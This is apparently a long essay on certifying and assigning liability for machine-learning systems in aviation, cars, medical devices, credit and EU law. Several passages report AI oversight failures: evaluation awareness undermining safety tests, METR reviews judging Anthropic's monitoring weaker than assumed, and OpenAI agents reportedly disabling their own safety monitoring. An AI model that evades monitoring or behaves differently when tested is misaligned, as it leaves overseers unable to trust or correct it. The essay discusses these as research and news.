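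After training, the weights are fixed, and engineers can treat them as a detailed design. The program on the aircraft's computer must give the same outputs as the trained model, within a tolerance for rounding, and engineers can trace and test this in the ordinary way. The only gap in traceability is therefore between the network's purpose and its weights.

At level D, DO-178C does not require anyone to check that link, so a network whose failure would have only minor effects can largely follow the existing rules. From level C upwards the check is required, and a network needs something to replace that link.

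### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA, the European regulator, calls its replacement "learning assurance". The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) describes this as everything a developer systematically does to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the trained model meets its requirements and copes with new data and disturbed inputs.

Much of the work concerns data. The developer writes requirements for the data, much as programmers do for code. These cover each item's origin, accuracy and labelling, and whether the whole collection is complete and representative. So that people can check whether the data is representative, the developer lists the parameters of the operating domain, such as brightness or camera blur, and gives a range for each. Experts in the aircraft system and in machine learning then review the list.

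The developer needs a separate plan for the training process. They must record the choice of model, the loss function and the settings, and analyse how stable the learning algorithm is, including how much the results vary between runs with different random seeds.

The developer must also give evidence of generalisation, meaning that good results on known examples will carry over to new ones. Suppose that a developer could have ended up with any of M models and chose one by looking at n examples. By a standard result in statistics, the model's error rate on new cases from the same source is, with 95 percent confidence, higher than on those examples by at most

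√((ln M + 3) / 2n)

If the developer used the examples only for one final test, M is 1, and 15,000 examples keep the gap below one percentage point. If the developer also used them to pick the best of 20 candidates, M is 20, and 30,000 examples are needed. If the weights were trained on them, M is the number of models that training could have produced. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, for which the formula requires about 110 billion examples. Sharper formulas exist, but most are still too loose to be useful for large networks. EASA therefore asks for three separate data sets: one to train the model, one to choose between candidates and one for the final test.

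*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest concept paper, reports that EASA calls the description of the operating domain a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers cannot say which rule produced an output, but they can say that it arose under conditions the developer had declared. This is much weaker than tracing a line of code to a requirement, which shows a reviewer that the line does what someone asked for. Knowing that an output arose inside the operating domain shows only that it came from a region where errors were rare in tests.

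EASA will initially accept supervised learning (training on labelled examples) only up to level C, because it does not yet know how developers could meet some of the objectives at levels A and B. For learning from unlabelled data, the limit is level D.

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules on 10 November 2025, with general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA still had to respond to them in September. A second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, was still to come.

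EASA told a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur that it had released a third issue of the concept paper for comment on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). This issue adds reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, and operations in which EASA expects that no human may be present. According to the essay, it would also let developers use an assurance level one step lower if they show that a system makes flying safer overall, except where a failure could be catastrophic. That would be a real change, since certification has traditionally been based only on what happens when a system fails.

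The industry standard is also late. SAE and EUROCAE set up their committee in 2019, and its first vote on a draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee expected to publish the standard in June 2026, but in December its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The standard's first version will cover only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C.

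### Cars that fail without a fault

Like DO-178C, ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, has engineers test software units against their requirements, with more coverage for more dangerous functions. The standard deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But when a car's neural network misses a pedestrian in an unusual coat on camera, there may be no malfunction, because every chip works and the program multiplies the weights correctly.

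ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards of this second kind, which arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. Suppose testers find that the network misses pedestrians against a low sun. That hazardous scenario is now known, so the developer can collect more such pictures and retrain the network, or make the car slow down in those conditions. Developers continue until they can argue that few unknown hazards remain.

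For conventional software, the list of known hazards should only get shorter as engineers fix them. But retraining a model can make a previously safe scenario unsafe, so the developer has to recheck the scenarios already judged safe as well as the known hazards.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It covers safety requirements for the learned parts, the handling of data from collection onwards, and monitoring in use, and it calls for the developer to provide an argument that ties the evidence together. It sets no acceptable error rate, so the developer has to choose one and justify it. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members.

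These documents are not laws. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. European authorities approve automated driving systems before sale and audit how the manufacturer manages safety, so a developer there will probably have to show much of this work to an outsider.

### Medical devices: one very large unit

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, requires manufacturers to verify each software unit if a failure could injure someone. A unit is a part that the manufacturer has not divided further, and the manufacturer decides how far to divide. A network with a billion weights can therefore count as a single unit, and its maker can formally meet the requirement by testing the whole network against acceptance criteria. But the unit test then no longer serves its purpose, which was to make each part small enough to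 test thoroughly.

Medical device regulators have made more progress with updates. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety, and each retraining could be such a change. In December 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. According to the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A later update that follows the plan needs no new application.

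For a program that finds tumours in scans from two makes of scanner, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for a third, provided the new version finds at least 90 percent of tumours, with 95 percent confidence, on scans from each make. If the test uses 300 fresh scans with confirmed tumours from each make, the new version may miss at most 21 on any of them. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to keep the old version. A plan to "improve the model as new data arrives" would be too vague, and using the program to look for a different disease would need a new application.

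The FDA approves the tests that an updated model must pass, without seeing the checkpoint that patients will eventually depend on. This is sensible for trained models, because the manufacturer sets the pass mark before knowing the results and has to test the whole model after each change. But the tests can only catch harms that somebody thought of when writing the change plan. OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in 2025, and a change plan with the same omission would have allowed the update.

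### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies across industries. Its strictest rules for products concern "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of products such as medical devices, and software that screens job applicants. The Act does not mention modules, but it requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

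The Act does not specify what "appropriate" means. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to supply the detail, and if a provider follows their standards, its system will be presumed to comply. The two bodies missed their original deadline in 2025. For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider assesses the system itself, without an outside body.

The delay to the standards has pushed back the rules. Under the original text, most high-risk systems had to comply from 2 August 2026, and those built into regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sought to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on those two dates in May 2026. A provider should still check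 the current official text for the date that applies to its product, since the amendment also changes other parts of the Act.

A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider set out in advance do not count. This is close to the FDA's approach, but in most cases no authority will have reviewed the plan.

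Retraining on last month's data fits this definition badly. The purpose stays the same, but nobody knows whether the change affects compliance until someone has tested the new checkpoint. The provider therefore has to run the tests before it knows whether it needs a new assessment.

Most of these rules do not apply to aircraft and cars. Instead, the regulators of those industries must take the Act's requirements into account in their own rules, and EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as the response for aviation.

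### One claim about a delivery robot

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects all these different kinds of evidence, because collecting them is not enough to show that a system is safe. It starts with one claim about a stated use and divides it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly.

Suppose the delivery robot from earlier has a small camera network that recognises people so that the robot can slow down near them. The robot's laser scanner and brakes act as a separate monitor. The developer claims that, in daylight on the pavements of one district, the robot hits a person in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters.

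| Smaller claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drives only in the district and in daylight | A map limit and a light sensor stop it elsewhere | Monitor |
| The robot runs the checkpoint that engineers tested | The hashes match | Process |
| The test encounters are typical | Engineers drew them at random from a year of recordings, and used none in training | Data |
| The labels are right | Two people labelled each recording separately | Data |
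| The network misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000 | It missed nobody in 3,000 test encounters | Whole-model test |
| After a miss, the robot hits the person less than 1 time in 100 | It hit nothing in 300 re-enacted misses with a moving dummy | Monitor |

The last two rows give the result:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Each of the two bounds has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the developer can claim the result with at least 90 percent confidence. The multiplication is valid even if the camera and the laser do not fail independently, because engineers tested the laser and brakes on encounters that the camera network had missed.

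But the network missed nobody in the random sample, so those 300 misses must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from earlier versions or deliberately difficult scenes. If they are unlike the misses that will happen on the street, the figure of 1 in 100 is unfounded. This kind of weakness is easy to overlook in a table of evidence, so an assessor should look for it. If the developer cannot defend the last row, the case supports only 1 in 1,000.

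The hashes in the table show that the tests were run on the checkpoint installed in the robot. The other evidence documents the robot, but only the tests measure how often it misses people. After retraining, the rows on the district and the labels remain valid, but the engineers have to match the hashes again and repeat the tests in the last two rows, since the new network will miss different people.

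Assurance cases have missed fatal dangers. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case assumed the aircraft was safe, so they treated the work as paperwork and missed the danger. An assessor can guard against this by asking the developer which finding would have made them withdraw the claim. For the robot, one missed person among the 3,000 would have been enough.

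### Is careful work a substitute?

Supporters of learning assurance can point out that aviation has always relied on process evidence. Authorities trust level A software because of how it was developed, since nobody could test it for long enough, and airliners have become extremely safe under this system. Tracing code to requirements does not guarantee good behaviour either. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight control software that met its requirements pushed their noses down. It seems arbitrary to accept careful work as evidence for a program but reject it for a network.

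The reply is that "process" means something different in the two cases. Under DO-178C, the process includes people who read the product. A reviewer compares the line about 500 feet with the requirement and sees that it is wrong. In learning assurance, people examine the data, the settings and the test scores, but nobody can examine the weights in this way. A certificate based on this evidence shows that the developer was diligent, but not what the network has learned.

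If EASA's scheme had applied to Dean Pomerleau's driving network, he would have had to document his recordings, keep separate data sets and list the parameters of the operating domain. If "type of roadside" had been on the list, someone would have noticed that every road in the recordings had a grass verge. Without it, he could have met every objective with a network that steered by the grass. The scheme would have improved his chances of catching the problem because it makes experts review the list, but it depends on them to think of the right parameter.

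The objection is strongest for the most dangerous uses. For an aircraft system as a whole, authorities want major failures to happen less than once in 100,000 flight hours. A hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day could show this by going 300 days without a failure. For hazardous failures the limit is once in 10 million hours, and the same fleet would need about 82 years. So up to level C, tests of the whole system can largely make up for the missing link, and process evidence only has to show that the tests were fair and that the right checkpoint is on board. Above level C, certification would have to rely mostly on process evidence, which is too weak for that as long as nobody can read the product. EASA and the SAE committee both stop at level C. They describe this as caution with a new technology, but the limit also falls about where direct testing stops being practical.

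Good test scores are not enough to make the case for certification. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) lists what else aerospace developers need, including representative data, traceability and a deterministic fallback.

### General-purpose models: low risk because of limited ability

A general-purpose language model has no single use, so nobody can define an operating domain for it or say in advance how bad a failure could be. The EU AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not require them to get an outside certificate before release. The closest thing to certification is a risk report that the developer writes and outsiders review.

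Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is built much like an assurance case. The part on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, divides its argument into eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do much harm unnoticed. The third is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up everywhere but that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports the third claim with experience from earlier models, an analysis of how it trained these ones, and tests of their behaviour. Further claims say that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The report draws on process evidence, whole-model tests and monitors, as the case for the delivery robot does, but it does not conclude with a failure rate.

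Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, checked this part in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it, but the safeguards and the alignment training convinced them much less. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

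Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their reasoning resembles how aviation treats a level D system, where an authority accepts weaker evidence about the software because a failure would do little damage. This judgement remains valid for an aircraft part, since a cabin light does not become more dangerous when its maker updates the software. A language model's abilities, however, grow with each version, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

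It also lists evaluation awareness, where a model recognises when someone is testing it. This undermines the 3/n rule. If the model behaves differently in tests, 3,000 clean results are weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. The developer of the delivery robot does not have this problem, because the robot's camera network cannot act on the difference between a recorded street and a real one.

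METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk that models speed up research and development in dangerous ways. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR had much more access to non-public data for the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An approval based on a model's limited abilities therefore needs to expire once those abilities pass an agreed limit, and the developer should measure each new model's abilities before relying on the old argument. Past that limit, the case for safety has to rest on the claims about training and monitoring, which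 the October reviewers did not think were strong enough to support it.

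## Explaining a failure and deciding who answers for it

After an accident, investigators have to find out what went wrong, and someone usually has to pay for the damage. With trained models, it is often possible to say who should answer for a failure without knowing what inside the network caused it.

### A fault with an address

Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in North America, some of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the causes in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). One cause of the last accident was a counter in the program. If the counter held any value except zero, the program checked the position of a turntable that shaped the beam. The program added 1 to the counter each time it ran a certain routine, but the counter could only hold values up to 255, so every 256th time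 it went back to zero. If the operator pressed a key at that moment, the program skipped the check.

The repair set the counter to a fixed value instead of adding 1. An investigator can point to the faulty line, find out who wrote it, and write a test that fails before the repair and passes after it. The lack of hardware safety locks, which the manufacturer had included in earlier machines, also contributed to the failure, but the fault in the program was clear.

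### The man with the umbrella

Suppose a delivery robot runs into a man stepping out of a doorway and breaks his ankle. The company first has to preserve the exact model checkpoint, the camera images, the laser measurements, the brake commands, the software settings and the training record. Otherwise, that night's automatic update may delete the version that failed.

The company holds nearly all of this evidence, so outsiders depend on its cooperation. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days to form their own view of a hacking incident involving the company's agents.

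The parts of the robot that have specifications are quick to check. According to the log, the laser first measured the man 0.6 metres ahead, and the monitor applied the brakes at once. The robot was moving at 2 metres a second and needs 1 metre to stop from that speed, so it hit him. The monitor still met its specification, which only requires it to stop the robot for stationary objects. If the camera network had recognised the man in the doorway, the robot would already have slowed to 1 metre a second. It would then have needed 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres to brake, plus at most 0.1 metres of travel before the next laser measurement. The robot would have stopped in time, so the missed detection caused the injury.

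Next, the engineers replay the stored pictures through the checkpoint, and it misses the man again. Replaying usually reproduces a camera network's failure if the settings and hardware are the same. It is harder with a chatbot that picks its words at random, because a rare harmful answer may take hundreds of replays to reappear unless the company stored the random numbers. Replaying an agent's work also requires a copy of the files and web pages it used, because the originals may have changed since.

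The engineers then edit the pictures. The network detects the man when they remove the umbrella, but still misses him when they change the umbrella's colour or brighten the scene. An edit may change more than intended, so the engineers also stage new scenes in the rain. The network misses 70 of 200 people under open umbrellas and none of 200 people without one. The engineers can now say that the robot would have detected the man if he hadn't had an umbrella, which is a causal explanation a court can understand.

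The lack of parts stops the inquiry at the next step. With the Therac-25, investigators could trace the accident to a faulty line of code. The camera network has no line of code about umbrellas and no part specified to handle them. The methods for finding features and circuits might show which units respond to umbrellas, but not that any of them is faulty. As a result, the engineers don't know whether the network also misses people under parasols or people carrying large boxes, and they have to think of each possibility and test it. For the same reason, they have to test the whole network again after repairing the fault.

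Investigators face the same difficulty with large language models. In October 2026 OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for two cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Would another training run have seen him?

The engineers can still look for a cause outside the network. They search the training data and find that only 11 of its 40,000 pictures of people contain an open umbrella, because the company made its recordings in a dry summer. They add 500 pictures with umbrellas and retrain, and the new network recognises the man.

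This result isn't conclusive, because two runs of the same recipe fail on different cases, and the new network might have recognised him without the extra pictures. To find out, the engineers have to train several networks on each set of data. Suppose they train five on the old data and five on the new. If all five old-data networks miss him and none of the new-data networks do, chance is an unlikely explanation, because randomly dividing the ten networks into two groups of five would produce that split only once in 252 times. If only three of the old-data networks miss him and none of the new-data networks do, the figure is one in 12, and the engineers need more runs.

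Bitwise reproducible training doesn't remove this problem, because adding a single picture changes the rest of the run, as changing one bit of one weight did for Summers and Dinneen. The inquiry stops here because training isn't repeatable in a wider sense, in that the same recipe gives different failures. Ten runs are affordable for a small camera network but not for a large language model, so an explanation based on the training data will often remain a plausible guess.

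Deployment and use are easier to investigate. The company can compare hashes to see whether the robot ran the right checkpoint, and check whether someone had moved the camera or let the lens get dirty. The engineers also look at the operating domain document, which limits the robot to daylight and one district but doesn't mention weather, even though all the recordings were from a dry summer. Unlike the fault in the network, which nobody wrote, this omission can be traced to the people who wrote and approved the document.

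Some failures appear only in real use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way for OpenAI to detect and diagnose them from how users respond to a model. This method also depends on records of what happened.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), written long before large trained models existed, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer failures. Many people work on a system, so each can blame the others. Developers treat bugs as inevitable, and so as nobody's fault. People blame the computer. Software companies claim ownership of their programs but use their licences to refuse liability for the damage those programs cause.

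Training makes the problem of many hands worse. Parnas thought of a module as a responsibility assignment, so the way a modular program is divided also shows whom to ask about a fault. In a trained network, the people who recorded the pictures, labelled them and chose the settings have all influenced the same weights. A company can instead assign responsibilities by role, which does not require the model to have parts. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how this works for developers of general-purpose models. They have to name who is responsible for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give those people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

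Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines will cause some harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. We hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do after it has learned. Matthias concluded that society would have to give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

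Matthias was thinking mainly of machines that go on learning in use. Most deployed models stay fixed, so their makers can test the exact thing they sell and have more control than he assumed. But his argument doesn't depend entirely on learning in use. The engineers had the final camera network and still did not know that it would miss the man with the umbrella.

The usual reply is that deploying a system nobody can verify is itself an act, and whoever decides to do it knows what kind of risk they are taking. A dog owner cannot predict which visitor the dog will bite, but can be responsible for letting it loose. The robot company knew even more, because it had test results. If they show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, and the fleet meets 100,000 people a year, the company has accepted up to 100 misses a year. It could decide whether that risk was acceptable without knowing that this man would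 be one of the people missed. Deborah Johnson takes a related view in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), where she argues that whether a responsibility gap arises depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, not on the technology.

I find no good answer in Matthias to this reply where the question is who should pay.

The reply is less convincing about blame. Suppose the company had included rain in the operating domain, collected thousands of umbrella pictures and tested thoroughly, and the robot had still missed one man. Nobody would have done anything wrong. The same can be true when a carefully tested vaccine harms one patient in a million, yet few people conclude that nobody answers for vaccines.

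*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) separates culpability from the duty to explain one's actions to the people affected and to the public. The gap in explanation is real, because a company can compensate the man in full and still be unable to tell him why the network missed him.

### Eight applicants

Chance in training also raises a question of fairness. Suppose a lender trains two credit models from the same recipe with different seeds and tests them on 100 past applicants whose repayment history it knows. Each model predicts 90 of them correctly, but the two disagree on 8. Each is right on 4 of those 8, so the lender has no reason to prefer either model. The seed of whichever model it picks then determines the predictions for those 8 applicants.

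Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun named this predictive multiplicity in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). It affects simple linear models as well as neural networks. They studied linear models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and in one dataset the predictions for 44 percent of people depended on which of the nearly equally accurate models someone chose.

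Being one of the 8 does not necessarily mean the lender has wronged you. Any lender has to set a cutoff, and human loan officers disagree about borderline cases too. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whose work Cooper and co-authors discuss, argue that arbitrariness is not a problem in itself but becomes one when the same arbitrary decision shuts a person out of many opportunities. If ten lenders use their own models, and each independently has a one-half chance of refusing a borderline applicant, the chance that all ten refuse is 1 in 1,024. If all ten buy their scores from one company, the chance is 1 in 2.

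Arbitrariness is also harder to defend when the decision-maker owes people reasons, as a court or a welfare office does. If training the model with a different random seed would have led to an approval, the choice of seed doesn't justify the refusal.

One of several remedies open to a lender is to train many models, combine their predictions, and decline to decide automatically when the models disagree too much, as *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) proposes. Self-consistency measures how often two of the models agree about a person. If 9 of 10 models approve an applicant, 36 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or 80 percent. If 8 approve, only 29 pairs agree, or 64 percent. With a threshold of 75 percent, the lender would decide the first case automatically and send the second to a human reviewer. This requires ten training runs, which take little computation for a credit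 model. The reviewers may also be inconsistent, but they can ask for more information.

Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas point out in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) that a choice among equally accurate models is also an opportunity. If using one of the models would lead a lender to refuse fewer people from a disadvantaged group, the lender can use it without losing accuracy, and has little excuse for not looking for such a model.

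### Code that is not a fixed rule

Lawyers who study the internet often use the phrase "code is law", meaning that software regulates people much as laws do. For example, a website that won't register anyone under 18 enforces an age limit. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) argue in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* that this idea assumes code made of fixed if/then rules, and that training doesn't fit that assumption. Engineers write code that produces models, and running it again can produce a model that gives the same applicant a different credit score, so the code alone doesn't determine the score.

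Cooper and colleagues distinguish the randomness that an algorithm uses on purpose from the effects of hardware and low-level software. The former follows known probabilities, so people can reason about it mathematically, but the latter may not. As evidence that the latter matters, they cite a study by Shangshu Qian and others, who repeatedly trained models with the same seed. Measures of fairness varied by up to 12.6 percent between runs, and in some cases one model met a US legal threshold for fairness while another from the same procedure did not.

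Legal scrutiny mostly covers individual decisions and the error rates of single models. Cooper and colleagues want it to cover the range of models that a training procedure could have produced as well. They accept that judges also vary. But unpredictability is considered a defect in the legal system, which has ways to reduce it, such as requiring judges to explain their decisions and allowing appeals.

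Part of this argument is out of date, because engineers can now remove much of the hardware variation. Cooper and colleagues themselves described that variation as a fact about practice, not a necessary feature of machine learning. They also acknowledge that a deployed checkpoint with repeatable settings is a fixed function that gives the same applicant the same score every time. In that respect it resembles a rule, but it differs from a law because nobody wrote it and another random seed would have produced a different function. It therefore makes sense to ask how many of a lender's training runs would have refused a particular applicant, and the lender can answer without examining the network's internals.

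### Product liability in the European Union

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the old rules still cover earlier products. The directive expressly counts software as a product. If a defective product kills or injures someone, damages private property or destroys private data, the manufacturer has to pay, even if it took every care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

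The recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, come close to answering Matthias. In the Council of the EU's text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in a warning.

The man with the broken ankle would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the logs and the umbrella tests. The company may have to compile new documents from what it holds, and the court may require it to present them clearly. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets.

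The court must presume that the robot was defective if the company fails to disclose what it should, if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Leaving out a log that the law requires counts as breaking such a rule. In complicated cases, where proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure, the court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The recitals include machine learning as an example of such difficulty, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, or even why its workings make proof difficult. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

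It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. The test is whether anyone could have found the defect, so being unable to explain it is not enough. The engineers found the problem with umbrellas by staging 200 scenes, which they could have done before the accident. The defence is more likely to succeed for a failure that occurs only with one obscure combination of words. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances.

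It is harder to say how safe people are entitled to expect a robot to be. The company could argue that its robots injure fewer people than bicycle couriers do. The directive sets no acceptable failure rate, so courts will have to decide how much weight to give such statistics when one person has been hurt.

The directive addresses the problem of many hands by letting the injured person claim the full amount from any liable company. If the robot maker bought a defective camera network from a supplier, the injured person can claim from either company, and the two can settle the shares between themselves. Contracts cannot remove the injured person's rights, so the directive ends what Nissenbaum calls "ownership without liability" for the harms it covers.

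One defence does assume that products have separate parts. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product becomes liable as its manufacturer, unless it proves that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. This is easy to apply to someone who replaces a robot's wheels. If a courier firm retrains the camera network on its own pictures, every weight may change, which would leave the firm no unaffected part to identify. Its best evidence would come from replaying the incident on the original checkpoint. If that checkpoint also misses the man with the umbrella, the fault was probably there before the retraining, though a court would still have to accept this in place of proof about an unaffected part.

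### Harms outside the directive

The eight credit applicants cannot claim under these rules, because neither purely financial loss nor discrimination is grounds for a claim by itself. They have to rely on other laws, including national rules that usually require a claimant to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the harm.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it on 6 October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

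Causation is expensive to prove for trained models. Suppose a rejected loan applicant shows that a careful lender would have checked its training data for errors. The lender can reply that its model would have refused the application anyway. Testing that reply requires retraining the model several times on corrected data, which the lender can do but the applicant can't.

The proposal may return. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in a debate in October 2026. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose maker has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

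### What a refused applicant can ask

Applicants in the EU have a right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it used and how, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on case C-203/22.

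Giving the person affected the algorithm is not enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. Telling her how different data would have changed the result may be appropriate. If the firm considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see.

An earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA showed why such duties must apply to the company that calculates the score. As IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* explains, the lender would probably not have the information.

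A firm that uses a neural network can produce the kind of explanation the Court suggests by running the model again with changed data. It might find that €200 more in monthly income would have led to approval. This explanation is true and useful, and the firm can give it without looking inside the network. It is less clear that it describes the "principles actually applied", since nobody knows what principles, if any, a large network applies. The Court did not say that such an explanation will always be sufficient.

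The answer also holds for only one checkpoint. If the model had been trained with another seed, it might have approved the applicant on her existing income, or required €500 more. If the lender retrains the model before she applies again, she may earn the extra €200 and still be refused.

### A jury in Miami

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a US jury assigned responsibility without an explanation of the software's inner workings. In 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator.

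The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and gave them too much confidence in it. Tesla blamed the driver alone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The plaintiffs' case concerned decisions about where the system could operate and what drivers were told. People made these decisions, just as people decided to leave weather out of the delivery robot's operating domain. The plaintiffs had more trouble getting evidence. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, and that an expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer.

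The rules differ in how much anyone has to explain:

| Rule | What someone has to show | Does it need an account of the model's inner workings? |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | The product was not safe enough and caused the harm; in difficult cases, that this is likely | No |
| Defence for a company that modified a product | The defect relates to a part that the change did not affect | In effect yes, because it assumes separate parts |
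| National claims based on fault | Someone was careless, and this caused the harm | Not usually, but it may need evidence from retraining |
| The right to an explanation under the GDPR | Which personal data the company used, and how | Partly; changing the data and rerunning the model may be enough |
| Product liability as in *Benavides v. Tesla* | A defective design or inadequate warnings contributed to the harm | No |

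Not understanding the network is therefore a poor defence against most injury claims for a company that sells or uses a trained model. People who suffer only a financial loss are in a weaker position. An applicant refused credit can find out which of her data counted against her, but these rules do not require the lender to check whether another training run would have approved her.
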